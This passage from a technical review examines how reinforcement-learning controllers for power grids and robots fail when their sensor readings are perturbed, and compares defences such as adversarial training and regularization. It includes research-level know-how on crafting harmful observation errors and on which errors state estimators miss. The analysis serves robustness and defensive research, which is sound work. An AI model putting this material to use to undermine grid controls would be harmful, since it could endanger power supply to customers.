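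A direct test would apply a pose error of known size and direction to an arm or hand policy with a separate force limit, hold the error for the whole run, and report the force at each error size. Noseworthy and colleagues must have recorded both pose error and force in their 855 trials, so breaking down force by error size might need no new experiments. *MDPO* (2026) offers a suitable way to score such a test. It trains hand policies on a standard set of constrained tasks and limits both the accumulated cost and the highest cost in any single state. Its cost grows with the severity of the violation, whereas the usual cost of 0 or 1 counts a press 1 newton over the limit the same as one 50 newtons over.

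## Voltage, congestion and emergency control in power grids

A grid controller relies on meter readings from across a network too large to inspect. Researchers have tested learned policies with wrong readings on three grid tasks, which differ in the limits the policy must keep within and the time it has to act. Voltage limits below are in per unit, a fraction of the nominal value, so the normal band of ±5% is 0.95 to 1.05. A bus is a point in the network where lines, generators or customers connect.

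Voltage control keeps every bus of a local network inside that band while solar panels raise the voltage at noon and evening demand lowers it. In *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, Chung and Zhang (2026) trained a policy for this task on a simulated 123-bus network with 20 solar installations. Congestion management keeps the flow on each transmission line below its rating, and Tjhay and colleagues tested it on a 14-bus network. Emergency control starts after a fault has lowered the voltage. Its last resort is load shedding, which cuts off some customers to keep the rest supplied. In *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Emergency Control*, Wan, Zeng and Sun (2022) studied load shedding on a 39-bus network.

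| Task | What the policy observes | What it sets | Limit | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage control | bus voltages, battery charge, current device settings | solar inverters, capacitors, transformer taps, batteries | 0.95 to 1.05 at every bus | one decision per hour |
| Congestion management | generation, demand, line flows | connections inside substations | no lasting overload, no grid failure | one step every five minutes |
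| Emergency control | recent voltages at four buses, remaining load at three | share of load to cut at three buses | voltage back to 0.95 within four seconds | several decisions within seconds |

### From a wrong reading to a wrong setting

Running a network at a higher voltage wastes less energy, because delivering the same power takes less current and the heat lost in a line grows with the square of the current. Raising the voltage from 1.00 to 1.04 per unit cuts this loss by about 7.5% if demand stays the same. Rewarding a policy for low losses therefore favors operation near the upper voltage limit.

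Suppose such a policy has a target voltage of 1.04 at one bus. The true voltage is 1.04, but the meter reads 0.02 too low, at 1.02. The policy responds by raising the tap, which sets a transformer's ratio, by three steps. Each step in Chung and Zhang's network changes the voltage by 0.00625, so the true voltage rises by about 0.019 to 1.059, which is above the limit. The meter shows 1.039, almost exactly the target, so the policy gets no signal to undo the change.

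In congestion management, a low reading can keep the policy from acting. One of the controllers that Lehna and colleagues studied switched substations only when the most heavily loaded line reached 95% of its capacity. In the largest group of grid failures, which made up 39% of the total, that line carried on average 103% of its capacity one step before the failure. If the reading were 10% too low, it would be 93%, and the controller would not act. A reading that is too high causes needless switching, which also has drawbacks. In the same group of failures, the controllers had on average changed the layout of more than five substations.

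Emergency control leaves the least room for error. If the readings falsely show that the voltage has recovered, the policy sheds no load, and the voltage stays low and violates its limit within four seconds.

### What bad-data checks can catch

A state estimator can only flag a reading that disagrees with the others, so how well it detects bad readings depends on how many meters give information about the same quantity.

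With only one meter, the estimate equals the reading, so the difference between them is zero however wrong the meter is. With two equally accurate meters, the estimate lies halfway between their readings, so an error in either meter produces two differences of the same size. The software can then detect the error, but it needs a third meter to identify the faulty one.

The faulty reading also pulls the estimate towards itself, which hides part of the error. Suppose each meter has random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5%, and the software uses the usual threshold of three standard deviations. Ignoring those random errors, a single faulty reading must be off by about 2.1% to cross the threshold with two meters, and by about 1.8% with three. The faulty meter in the tap example was off by 1.9%, so it would go undetected with two meters and barely be caught with three.

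Conventional state estimators are also too slow to screen the readings behind a load-shedding decision, because they run every minute or every few minutes and the decision has to take effect within four seconds. The emergency policy must therefore use raw measurements or a much faster check.

### Voltage control: more violations, better reward

The 2021 test by Chen and colleagues described earlier compared learned policies with model predictive control, which plans its actions using a simplified model of the grid. The reward consisted of penalties for energy losses, overloaded lines and voltages outside their limits, so it was always negative. On a 6-bus network, the PPO policy scored −0.13 with correct readings, better than model predictive control at −0.67. With readings chosen to distort its actions, PPO fell to −5.91 and model predictive control only to −0.73.

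Chen and colleagues write that all their controllers were fairly robust to random errors, but in their own results for this network, random errors lowered PPO's reward from −0.13 to −3.11. In another test on the 6-bus network, deliberately chosen errors made the policy charge a battery at the time of highest demand, which overloaded a line for more than 8 of 24 hours.

Chung and Zhang's 2026 study counted voltage violations directly, with each bus outside the band at each hourly step counting as one violation. They trained a policy with double deep Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward of each possible action and picks the action with the highest estimate, and tested it on 50 simulated days, or 1,200 steps. They perturbed only the voltage readings, using a quick search for harmful errors and a more thorough one.

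| Voltage readings | Mean reward per day | Violations | Violations per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | −7.11 | 650 | 0.54 |
| Perturbed, quick search | −23.34 | 3,000 | 2.50 |
| Perturbed, thorough search | −19.96 | 5,437 | 4.53 |

The perturbation found by the thorough search caused 81% more violations than the one found by the quick search but left the policy with a better reward. Judging by reward would therefore have meant mistaking the less dangerous perturbation for the more dangerous one.

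Chung and Zhang trace the extra violations to errors that push the policy more consistently towards bad actions. They don't explain the better reward, but the way it combines penalties could. The reward follows an objective in which the voltage penalty grows with the square of the deviation from 1.00. A bus that is off by 0.10 is therefore penalized nearly as much as three buses that are off by 0.06, but it counts as only one violation. The reward also penalizes device switching and energy losses, which the violation count doesn't include.

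The thorough search also caused its damage with fewer extreme readings, pushing 44% of the perturbed voltages to the largest permitted error, against 92% for the quick search. Chung and Zhang conclude that the thorough search's perturbation was less than half as large, but the share of readings at the maximum does not give the average size of the error, so the true ratio is unknown.

### How large an error of 0.1 is

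Chung and Zhang say they chose a perturbation budget of 0.1 to challenge the policy without creating unrealistic states. They do not give its unit, but per unit is the most natural reading because their equations express voltages in per unit and the policy observes voltage magnitudes. An error of 0.1 would then be twice the permitted deviation of 0.05, so a bus at the upper limit of 1.05 could appear to be at the lower limit of 0.95.

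A policy that reads 0.90 at a bus whose voltage is really 1.00 responds correctly to the information it has by raising the voltage. Any controller that relies on its meters, learned or not, would break the limit, so the 5,437 violations do not by themselves show a weakness specific to learned policies. The error is also about 20 times what a voltage transformer of accuracy class 0.5 may produce near its rated voltage.

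A state estimator would probably also detect many of these errors. Buses joined by a short line normally have almost the same voltage, but these errors could make two neighbours appear to differ by up to 0.2 more than they do. Such a difference would imply a power flow inconsistent with the other meters' readings. A local network with few meters may not have enough readings to reveal the inconsistency.

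If the software rescaled the readings before perturbing them, the voltage error was smaller. For example, mapping a range of 0.8 to 1.2 onto 0 to 1 would turn a budget of 0.1 into an error of 0.04 per unit, which is less than the permitted deviation but eight times the error of a class 0.5 instrument. The study therefore supports the claim that large voltage errors cause many violations, but provides little evidence about errors of ordinary size. Tests at 0.005 and 0.02 per unit would have been more useful to a grid operator.

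### Zero violations after adversarial training

Chung and Zhang then trained two more policies on perturbed readings, one with each search, and tested both policies against both searches.

| Training | Reward, correct readings | Violations, quick search | Violations, thorough search |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the quick search | −6.88 | 0 | 257 |
| With the thorough search | −6.73 | 0 | 0 |

Training against the weaker search left the policy vulnerable to the stronger one. Training against the stronger search protected it against both, at least for the perturbations tested, and also gave the highest reward when the readings were correct.

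The ordinary policy had 650 violations with correct readings, while the policy trained with the thorough search had none even when readings could be off by twice the permitted deviation. This difference looks suspiciously large, and some of it may have come simply from better training. The ordinary policy was probably a weak baseline, since it learned more slowly and reached the lowest reward of the three in training.

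It is also unclear how any policy could hold voltages within 0.05 when its voltage readings may be wrong by 0.1. The policy may have learned to rely less on those readings. The battery charge and current device settings were never perturbed, and demand varied only between 80% and 120% of 15 basic load profiles, three of them reserved for testing, so a few settings that work in all these conditions might be enough. The study did not check this by comparing the policy with one that receives no voltage readings. Ignoring the readings would be a sensible defence on this network but dangerous on one where demand or solar output can change unexpectedly.

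Another drawback of the defence was frequent switching, which wears out tap changers and capacitors. The policy trained with the thorough search made 8.7 device changes per step under the quick search and 6.2 under the thorough one. Without a figure for correct readings, it is unclear how much of this switching the errors caused.

### Congestion management and the difference between robustness and resilience

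Much of the research on congestion uses the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions, in which a controller must keep a simulated grid running for as long as possible. *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (Pan, Lee and colleagues, 2021) showed that winning controllers could lose more than 90% of their performance. Out of a maximum of 864 steps, one winner's average survival fell from 738 to 35 and another's from 864 to 7.

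In those tests, an adversary disconnected power lines, and the controllers observed the change correctly. The result therefore concerns sudden changes to the grid itself rather than wrong observations.

Two findings are still relevant to observation errors. First, the ranking of controllers on an undisturbed grid did not hold under disturbance. Without disconnections, the winning controller, from the Korean institute KAIST, survived 790 steps, against 451 for a competitor from Nanyang Technological University. Under disconnections chosen to hurt the KAIST controller, it survived 18 steps and the competitor 98. Second, adversarial training raised the KAIST controller's survival under attack from 46 to 333 steps and let it complete every undisturbed run, but under attack the grid still failed well before the end.

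In 2021, Chen and colleagues perturbed the readings given to a congestion policy, which cut its average reward from 202 to 42. Even with correct readings, the policy lasted only about 18 steps, or an hour and a half at five minutes per step, so it was a poor example of what learned controllers can do.

In 2025, Tjhay and colleagues used a stronger controller, a published agent available with the Grid2Op simulator. They averaged results over 35 runs of up to 8,064 steps (28 days). Because the AI Act leaves a gap on measurement, they proposed separate measures for robustness, the ability to keep performing while the readings are wrong, and resilience, the ability to recover after performance has dropped.

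To measure robustness, they counted changed actions and steps survived, as described earlier, and recorded how much reward the controller lost, how much it earned per action, and how similar the new action was to the old one. Reward per action matters because a controller's mistakes can be masked when it corrects them with further switching. To measure resilience, they compared the perturbed run with an unperturbed one, recording the time the reward took to reach its lowest point, the time it took to recover, the total gap between the two reward curves, and differences in the state of the grid.

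They then perturbed the readings in three ways.

- **Random meter failures.** At each step, one of the half-hour meter faults described earlier hit a single reading with a probability between 20% and 100%. Faults lasted 6 steps on average, so at 100% about six were active at any time.
- **Small errors at every step.** Every reading could be off by up to 10%, in whatever direction made the controller's preferred action look worst.
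- **A learned perturbation.** A second policy chose when to interfere and how, with the aim of lowering the controller's reward.

Under the first two perturbations, the controller's total reward and survival time stayed above 90% of normal in every case except the highest rate of meter failures. Random failures noticeably lowered the reward per action, so the controller was switching more to achieve the same result. The learned perturbation cut all three measures to below 30% of normal.

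In that last experiment, the 10% cap applied only to some of the learned perturbation's options. It could also replace readings with zero or a very large number, and a working state estimator would catch many such values. The perturbation also chose when to act, and the experiment does not separate the effect of size from the effect of timing. It therefore does not show that well-timed errors of 10% would bring down the grid.

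The other measures give a more complicated picture.

| Perturbation | Actions changed per 1,000 steps | Drops in reward per 1,000 steps | Gap between reward curves per 1,000 steps | Steps for the grid's state to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random failures, 20% | 6.1 | 0.64 | 47 | 331 |
| Random failures, 100% | 33.7 | 0.84 | 78 | 304 |
| Up to 10% at every step | 1.7 | 0.62 | 10 | 452 |
| Learned | 53.4 | 0.38 | 109 | 1,057 |

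The learned perturbation did by far the most damage but caused the fewest drops in reward per 1,000 steps, probably because the grid failed early. A collapsed grid produces no further drops, and a long decline that ends in failure counts only once. The gap between the reward curves has a similar flaw, since it was larger for random failures at a rate of 40% (146) than for the learned perturbation or for random failures at 100%. Resilience figures are therefore of little use without survival times.

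Small errors at every step changed fewer than two actions per 1,000 steps, probably because a controller of this kind usually leaves the grid alone until a line nears its capacity. When the errors did change an action, the new one somewhat resembled the old, with a similarity of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. After random failures, the similarity was about 0.005, so the controller recommended something almost entirely different.

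Recovery was often slow. In one run with small errors, the reward fell for about 190 steps (roughly 16 hours) and took another 110 (roughly 9 hours) to climb back. Such a delay may be acceptable for a limit on cost, but not for an overloaded line, which protection equipment can disconnect within minutes. Resilience is a useful second measure for a controller that has stayed within its limits, but it can't replace robustness where a single violation sets off a cascade.

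Tjhay and colleagues also mapped which readings, when wrong, most often changed the action. These included several line flows and the demand at one substation. An operator could use such a map to decide where a second meter would help most.

### Emergency control and batteries in buildings

Wan and colleagues tested load shedding with three reinforcement learning algorithms. They penalized the policy heavily if the voltage had not recovered to 0.95 within four seconds, and also penalized it for the load it cut. They compared observation errors that only disturbed the policy's action with errors that steered it towards shedding no load. By their measure, both kinds changed the observations by 0.06 on average.

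With correct readings, the policy scored −2,301, and the voltage was below its required recovery curve 0.7% of the time. Reading errors that only disturbed the action lowered the score to between −5,719 and −9,539, but the time below the curve rose only to 0.9%. The policy probably cut more load than necessary, which is expensive for customers but does not endanger the grid. Errors that steered the policy towards inaction lowered the score to between −17,202 and −27,158 and raised the time below the curve to between 27% and 39%. Runs stopped early once the voltage stayed too low for more than four seconds, so these scores may understate the harm.

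The policy receives several recent observations, and their proposed defence replaces the newest with the one that differs from it most, on the assumption that a false reading will stand out from earlier ones. Against the five steering perturbations, this reduced the time below the curve to between 0.7% and 16%. Wan and colleagues say that the defence does not weaken the policy when the readings are correct, though the score fell by about 5%, from −2,301 to −2,415.

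The defence assumes that the older readings are right. If a meter has been wrong for the whole window, the replacement is as wrong as the original. After a real fault, the voltage changes quickly, so the most different recent observation may be out of date.

*A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah, 2024) studies the customer's side of the grid, where a policy charges and discharges a home battery to lower and smooth the building's demand. Consumption is measured relative to the same building without a learned controller, so a value above 1 means the controller increases consumption. One policy, which chose among 20 fixed charging levels, reached 0.88 with correct readings. Errors in the readings that changed about 99% of its actions raised this only to between 0.91 and 0.93, because most changes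 were to a nearby charging level.

Errors designed to make the battery charge when it should discharge had much worse effects. With an error budget of 0.05 on rescaled readings, a policy with a continuous range of actions reached a consumption of 1.24 and daily peaks of 1.93, while the policy with fixed levels reached only 0.96 and 1.14. Limiting the controller to fixed actions made it more robust here, but it had the opposite effect on one laboratory vehicle described earlier, where a small error switched the policy to an entirely different manoeuvre. The battery's actions form a scale, so a small error usually changes the chosen action only slightly.

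Broda-Milian and colleagues also checked whether the errors would be noticeable. With a budget of 0.03 for most readings, 97.6% of the changes from one step to the next stayed within the normal range, so a simple alarm for sudden jumps would miss most of them. The same fault in the software of many home batteries could destabilize a grid, although a single battery cannot.

### Correcting the readings first

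Researchers at first mostly studied how badly a policy could fail. In 2026 they have paid more attention to what happens to measurements before they reach the policy. In *Data-Assimilation-Assisted Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Control under Load Uncertainty*, Hu, Bao and colleagues (2026) corrected noisy information about demand before the controller received it. Data assimilation combines a model's forecast with new measurements and gives more weight to whichever is less uncertain. If a forecast of 100 megawatts and a reading of 110 megawatts each have a standard deviation of 5 megawatts, the combined estimate is 105 megawatts with a standard deviation of about 3.5 megawatts.

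One study trained PPO policies to adjust generators and reconnect lines, froze them, and ran them on identical scenarios with uncorrected demand estimates, corrected estimates and true demand. The correction reduced the error in the demand estimates and improved control. When a simple rule-based controller replaced PPO, the correction also kept the grid running longer and reduced overloads. More accurate demand estimates can therefore help a controller without retraining.

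The simulated grid used a simplified power flow model that sets all voltages to their nominal values, so it can show overloads but not voltage violations. The correction also relies on a reasonable idea of how the errors behave. A meter with a lasting bias would continually skew the estimate in one direction.

Sahu and Davis (2023), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Automatic Voltage Control under Cyber-Induced Uncertainty*, have the controller estimate the true state of the grid from unreliable voltage readings. Their model assigns fixed probabilities to a reading being correct, falling in a neighbouring interval, or falling in any other interval. The controller keeps a probability for each possible true state and updates it with every reading. This is hard to scale because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of buses. With 20 voltage intervals per bus, three buses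 have 8,000 possible states and nine have about 512 billion. The fixed probabilities also describe random corruption better than errors that depend on the policy or persist for hours.

Two other studies come closer to the conditions in real local networks. *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Congestion Management in Low-Voltage Grids* (2026) combines noisy readings with unmetered buses and wrong values for the electrical properties of the lines. These problems occur together in practice because operators of such networks often have poor records as well as few meters. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) tests policies under noise, under bounded errors in the measured quantities alone, and on real demand and solar records from outside the training data. The last test is useful because unfamiliar weather can also make a policy fail, and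 an operator needs to know whether to check the meter or retrain the controller. The noise in this study has a standard deviation of 0.5 or 1.0, presumably on rescaled readings, because 0.5 per unit would be ten times the permitted voltage deviation.

### Penalties in place of limits

Most of these policies have no separate cost limit, so they are not safe RL policies in that sense. Chung and Zhang penalize voltage deviations in the reward, along with switching and losses. Chen and colleagues use a weighted sum of penalties, Wan and colleagues deduct a large amount for a failed recovery, and Sahu and Davis deduct 100 for each bus outside its limits. The policies of Pan and colleagues receive no reward after a blackout. Several of these papers state the grid's limits as constraints but turn them into penalties for training, so a constraint in the problem statement does not show that the policy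 was trained under one.

The difference matters less in theory than it may seem. Suppose that a policy $\pi$ maximizes $J_r - \lambda J_c$ for a fixed penalty weight $\lambda$. For any other policy $\pi'$ that has no more cost than $\pi$,

$$J_r(\pi') \le J_r(\pi) + \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi') - J_c(\pi)\big) \le J_r(\pi).$$

So $\pi$ is also the best policy under a constraint whose limit equals the cost of $\pi$. An ideal penalty policy has no more slack than an ideal constrained one, and there is no reason to expect a constrained grid policy to withstand errors that make a penalized one fail.

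In practice, the penalty does not ensure that the policy meets the limit. Chung and Zhang's ordinary policy had 13 violations per simulated day with correct readings, a level that no operator would have chosen. The thorough search raised this to 109, but the policy had not been meeting a limit even with correct readings. A constrained policy would allow a sharper test, because it meets its limit with correct readings and one could measure how large an error makes it exceed that limit.

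*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) lists studies that apply safe RL to voltage control, most of them to reduce voltage deviations, losses or control costs. Wang, Yu and colleagues had already written the problem as a constrained Markov decision process in 2020. These studies mainly address changing demand and solar output and inaccurate network models, so robustness to wrong meter readings has to be tested separately. The 2026 study of low-voltage grids comes closer to addressing wrong readings because it requires a policy that keeps the grid within its limits when readings are noisy and incomplete.

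The closest evidence for constrained grid policies comes from the hybrid-car and left-turn experiments described earlier, where policies with a separate cost limit became much less safe when researchers perturbed their readings. Both results suggest that a cost limit alone would not protect a grid policy, but neither experiment involved a network in which one overloaded line can cause the next to fail.

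A direct test could use mostly existing tools. Researchers could train a constrained policy on Chung and Zhang's network until it keeps every voltage within the band, then add random and lasting errors of 0.5%, 1% and 2% to its readings, with a state estimator removing the errors it can detect. Comparing the policy's voltage violations at each error size with those of a conventional controller given the same readings would show how much risk remains after the usual checks.

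## Training policies to withstand perturbed observations

A developer can prepare a policy for perturbed observations in three ways: training it on them, penalizing it when small changes in its observations change its actions, or making it keep a set distance from its constraint. The evidence on the first two conflicts. In 2022, Liu and colleagues found that training on harmful observations cut the Car-Run cost from 184 to almost zero, while penalties left most policies unsafe. In 2026, Fan and colleagues retested the policies Liu's team had released and found nearly the opposite.

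### Adversarial training

In ordinary PPO-Lagrangian training, the multiplier $\lambda$ responds only to violations that occur with correct readings. Adversarial training applies the cost limit to runs in which the readings are already wrong. Liu and colleagues write the problem as

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi\circ\nu) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi\circ\nu) \le d \ \text{ for every } \nu \text{ within the budget.}$$

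No algorithm can try every $\nu$, so they train against one at a time, either the maximum-cost or the maximum-reward perturbation of the current policy. With a multiplier, the problem becomes

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\, \max_\pi\; J_r(\pi\circ\nu) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi\circ\nu) - d\big),$$

and the software recomputes $\nu$ as the policy changes. One round runs as follows.

1. The policy controls the simulated robot for a batch of runs on false readings. The simulator still computes reward and cost from the true state.
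2. A PPO-Lagrangian update changes the policy, pairing each action with the false reading that led to it. The multiplier rises if the cost of these perturbed runs is over the limit.
3. Two extra networks learn how much reward and cost to expect after each action in each true state. PPO-Lagrangian doesn't need them, but the search for harmful readings does.
4. The software raises the perturbation budget slightly, until it reaches 0.05 for cars or 0.025 for drones and ants.
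5. For the next batch, the search starts from each true state and adjusts the reading in up to 200 small steps that raise the expected cost (or reward), without leaving the budget.

The perturbation budget starts small because strong perturbations would keep an untrained policy from exploring. Training took 4 million simulated steps on Car-Run and 64 million on Ant-Circle. On a physical robot, a developer would have to deliberately feed the robot false readings while collecting data, which Liu and colleagues list as a limitation.

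In the earlier speed example, the limit is 1.5 and the sensor may be off by up to 0.05. The most harmful error makes the sensor read 0.05 too low, so the best policy under that error holds a measured speed of 1.45 and a true speed of 1.50. With a correct sensor, it drives at 1.45 and covers about 3% less distance than it would at the limit. Adversarial training gives the policy a margin only as large as the largest error used in training, because a larger margin would reduce reward. If the sensor later reads 0.10 too low, the true speed is 1.55 and the robot breaks the limit on every step.

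### When the training guarantees safety

Liu and colleagues claim that a policy that meets its cost limit under the maximum-cost perturbation is safe under every perturbation in the budget. The argument takes one line:

$$J_c(\pi\circ\nu) \le J_c(\pi\circ\nu_{MC}) \le d.$$

They also prove that a worst perturbation exists and that the adversary gains nothing by choosing readings at random.

As with any worst-case test, the claim holds only if $\nu_{MC}$ is the true worst case for the trained policy and the observation errors in deployment stay within the perturbation budget used in training.

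The first premise did not hold in the 2022 experiments, because the maximum-cost search did not find the worst-case perturbation. On every task except Car-Run, the policies trained against the maximum-cost perturbation had mean costs between 0.9 and 3.0 under that perturbation, within the limit of 5. Under the maximum-reward perturbation with the same budget, their costs were between 5.3 and 13.5.

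The learned cost estimate behind the search assumes correct readings from the next step onward, and it can be inaccurate even when that assumption holds. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) measures this error by comparing estimates with the average cost of 1,000 runs, and adds a cost term in training to correct it. The error could change which reading looks most harmful if it varies between actions, though a constant underestimate would not.

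Training against the maximum-reward perturbation gives a weaker guarantee. If the policy meets its cost limit under that perturbation, no perturbation within the budget can make it a tempting policy. The policy can still be unsafe, because it can exceed its cost limit while earning little reward. On Drone-Circle, policies trained this way had a cost of 2.4 under the maximum-reward perturbation but 12.3 under the action-difference perturbation.

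### State-adversarial regularization

Zhang and colleagues introduced state-adversarial regularization in 2020 for ordinary reinforcement learning. The policy collects its training data with correct readings. For each recorded state $s$, a search then finds the reading within the budget that changes the action distribution most, and the training loss includes a penalty for that change:

$$\ell = \ell_{\text{PPO-Lagrangian}} + \beta \max_{\tilde s} D_{KL}\big[\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|\tilde s)\big].$$

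The update holds the action distribution for the correct reading fixed and moves the distribution for the false reading towards it. The weight $\beta$ sets the importance of smoothness relative to reward and cost.

The justification is a bound on lost reward, which grows with the change in action probabilities. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) corrects an error in the bound's constant, which should be $2\max|r|/(1-\gamma)^2$. At a discount of 0.99 and a maximum reward of 1, the correction raises the constant from 19,802 to 20,000, so it hardly matters there. At that discount, a policy whose rewards lie between 0 and 1 can earn at most 100 in total, so the bound is informative only if wrong readings shift the action probabilities by less than half a percentage point on average. The cost bounds discussed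 earlier have the same practical weakness.

Smoothness also does little against a persistent error. Suppose the robot in the speed example aims for 1.49 and its sensor always reads 0.05 too low. If it corrects a tenth of the measured gap at each step, its true speed passes 1.5 on the third step. If it corrects a hundredth, it passes 1.5 on the 23rd. In both cases the speed climbs towards 1.54, and the robot breaks the limit for most of a 300-step run. The training runs use correct readings, so these violations never affect the multiplier.

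*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) illustrates a related problem with two bridges across a valley, one short and narrow, the other longer and wider. In fog the wide bridge is the better choice, but a smoothness penalty does not steer the policy towards it, because the penalty compares actions for neighbouring readings and does not account for what happens later.

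Smoothing has worked better where the aim is to preserve reward. In *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization* (2025), which trains policies to imitate recorded behaviour, smoothed policies earned more reward than adversarially trained ones under the worst perturbations tested. *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* (2026) uses a similar penalty to reduce the jitter that noisy readings cause in robots, which can damage them. Neither result concerns a cost limit.

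### A deliberate margin

A developer who knows how large the errors can be can also tighten the constraint directly. *Control Barrier--Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) gives the general form. Let $l(x) \ge 0$ mean that state $x$ is safe, let $\hat x$ be the estimated state, and let $E$ contain the errors that the estimate may have. The controller must then satisfy

$$\min_{\varepsilon \in E}\, l(\hat x + \varepsilon) \ge 0,$$

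so that every state consistent with the estimate is safe. For an obstacle, this amounts to enlarging it by the possible position error. *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty* (2025) does exactly this with circular obstacles and moves the outer boundary inward. *Dynamic Constraint Reconstruction Based Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2026) shortens the permitted range of each robot joint at both ends, in its case to allow for errors in estimated disturbances.

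These methods come from conventional control, but a safe RL developer could use the same idea by applying the cost at the tightened boundary during training. The car in the earlier braking example travels at 15 metres per second and needs 15 metres to stop. If its speed reading may be 3% too low, its true speed may be 15.45 metres per second, which requires 15.9 metres. If its distance reading may also be a metre too long, it should brake when the measured distance is 16.9 metres.

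This margin has physical units, and an engineer can derive it from a sensor's data sheet without searching a neural network. But the link between the readings and the constraint must be known, and it is not known for the 128 numbers that encode the images from the robot on the indoor track. The margin also requires enough room, so a car with 0.8 metres to spare on each side of its lane cannot keep a margin for a position error of one metre.

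Some training methods produce a safety margin indirectly. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) found that rewarding random actions while penalizing failure kept policies safe under stronger action noise than they had met in training. Such policies avoid states that leave them few safe options. In the 2022 tests with SAC-Lagrangian, however, more randomness did not protect against wrong readings. The results are compatible because action noise makes the robot's actions vary around the intended one, whereas a harmful reading changes the intended action itself.

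### The 2022 results

Liu and colleagues tested each kind of policy at its training budget. The table gives the higher of the mean costs under the maximum-cost and maximum-reward perturbations. The brackets show how much more or less reward the policy earned than the undefended policy when both had correct readings.

| Task | Undefended | Adversarial training, maximum cost | Adversarial training, maximum reward | Regularized | Regularized, maximum cost |
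|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 184.1 | 0.02 (−10%) | 0.04 (−11%) | 13.8 (−5%) | 3.3 (−2%) |
| Drone-Run | 79.0 | 13.5 (−24%) | 6.6 (−35%) | 52.4 (−2%) | 23.0 (−36%) |
| Ant-Run | 120.7 | 5.3 (−12%) | 1.6 (−15%) | 122.7 (0%) | 38.5 (−45%) |
| Car-Circle | 89.2 | 9.0 (−40%) | 2.2 (−39%) | 126.3 (−2%) | 91.1 (−2%) |
| Drone-Circle | 24.1 | 11.2 (−56%) | 6.8 (−49%) | 72.8 (−15%) | 54.7 (−32%) |
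| Ant-Circle | 80.6 | 9.0 (−35%) | 5.7 (−34%) | 82.2 (+6%) | failed to learn |

Adversarial training lowered the cost on all six tasks but often left it above the limit of 5. Training against the maximum-reward perturbation met the limit on three tasks, while training against the maximum-cost perturbation met it only on Car-Run. Training with random noise did not work as well, and the resulting policies still had a cost of 184 on Car-Run.

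In their original version, the regularized policies kept most of their reward, but they were far over the cost limit on five tasks and still had a cost of 13.8 on Car-Run. The variant in the last column replaces the reading that changes the action most with the one expected to produce the highest cost, and it met the limit only on Car-Run. Another variant, which used the maximum-reward reading, failed to learn three of the six tasks.

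Liu and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for these failures. The maximum-reward search tends to pick observations from more rewarding situations. The penalty then teaches the policy to act in those situations as it does in its actual, less rewarding one, so it unlearns how to earn reward.

The result for adversarial training also held with FOCOPS as the underlying algorithm, where the highest Car-Run cost fell from 27 to about 0.6.

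### The 2026 retest

Fan and colleagues perturbed the readings of the released policies for three tasks by up to 0.10, without access to the policies' networks. The table shows mean cost over 50 runs of one policy per setting.

| Policy | Car-Circle | Drone-Circle | Drone-Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 96.8 | 43.2 | 65.6 |
| Adversarial training, maximum cost | 65.1 | 43.2 | 108.2 |
| Adversarial training, maximum reward | 66.6 | 29.1 | 210.3 |
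| Trained on random noise | 71.9 | 46.7 | 259.2 |
| Regularized | 56.1 | 15.3 | 28.6 |
| Regularized, maximum cost | 0.8 | 9.9 | 0.0 |
| Regularized, maximum reward | 31.3 | 13.8 | excluded, almost no reward |

Here adversarial training reduced the Car-Circle cost by only about a third and seemed to make the drone less safe on the Run task. The regularized policies had lower costs than the undefended ones in every usable comparison, and the maximum-cost variant nearly eliminated violations on two tasks.

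Adversarial training helped against random errors. On Car-Circle, under random perturbations of the same size, the undefended policy had a cost of 48, while policies trained on perturbed readings had costs between 0.1 and 15. This matters for ordinary sensor noise, which is not adversarial.

### Why the studies disagree

The retest used a budget of 0.10, which is twice the training budget for the car and four times that for the drones, so the guarantee does not apply. The speed example suggests that the policies may have learned margins just large enough for their training budgets, leaving no room for larger errors. This is an inference, since neither study measured how far the policies stayed from their constraints. Fan and colleagues also ran the defended policies at 0.05, the car's training budget, which would be the fairest comparison, but their table of costs covers only 0.10.

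The undefended baseline of 65.6 on Drone-Run is also misleading, because the search through that policy's own network, described earlier, reached 267. The adversarially trained policies reached 108 and 210, so the table does not show that adversarial training made the policies worse.

The low costs of the regularized policies need the same caution. With access to the policy's network, the 2026 search raised the Car-Circle cost of the maximum-cost variant from 0.8 to 7.5, over the limit of 5. In the 2022 study, that variant had a mean cost of 91 on Car-Circle at half the perturbation budget, with a standard deviation of 17. None of the five trained policies can have had a cost close to zero, because the standard deviation across all runs would then have been at least 45. If the released policy was one of those five, and both studies measured errors on the same scale, its true worst-case cost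 at 0.10 must be far above 7.5. The 2026 search probably missed that worst case.

Several other differences may have contributed:

- **One policy per setting.** Training results vary between random seeds, and Fan and colleagues tested one policy where the earlier study averaged five.
- **Run length.** Drone-Run lasted 100 steps in 2022 and 300 in 2026. The cost of 13.5 for maximum-cost training was 13.5% of the steps in the first study, while 108 was 36% in the second.
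- **Scaling.** The 2026 budget applies to raw readings. If the 2022 software rescaled them first, the two budgets are not comparable. The undefended Car-Circle costs at 0.05 were similar in both studies, at 89 and 81, which suggests that scaling mattered little on that task.

The findings conflict less than they seem to, since a low cost may only mean that the search for harmful errors was weak. Adversarial training protected policies substantially at the training budget, but did little against harmful errors two to four times that size. Regularization left most policies unsafe even at the training budget. Its good results in 2026 came from a search that had already missed the worst case elsewhere.

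### The price in reward

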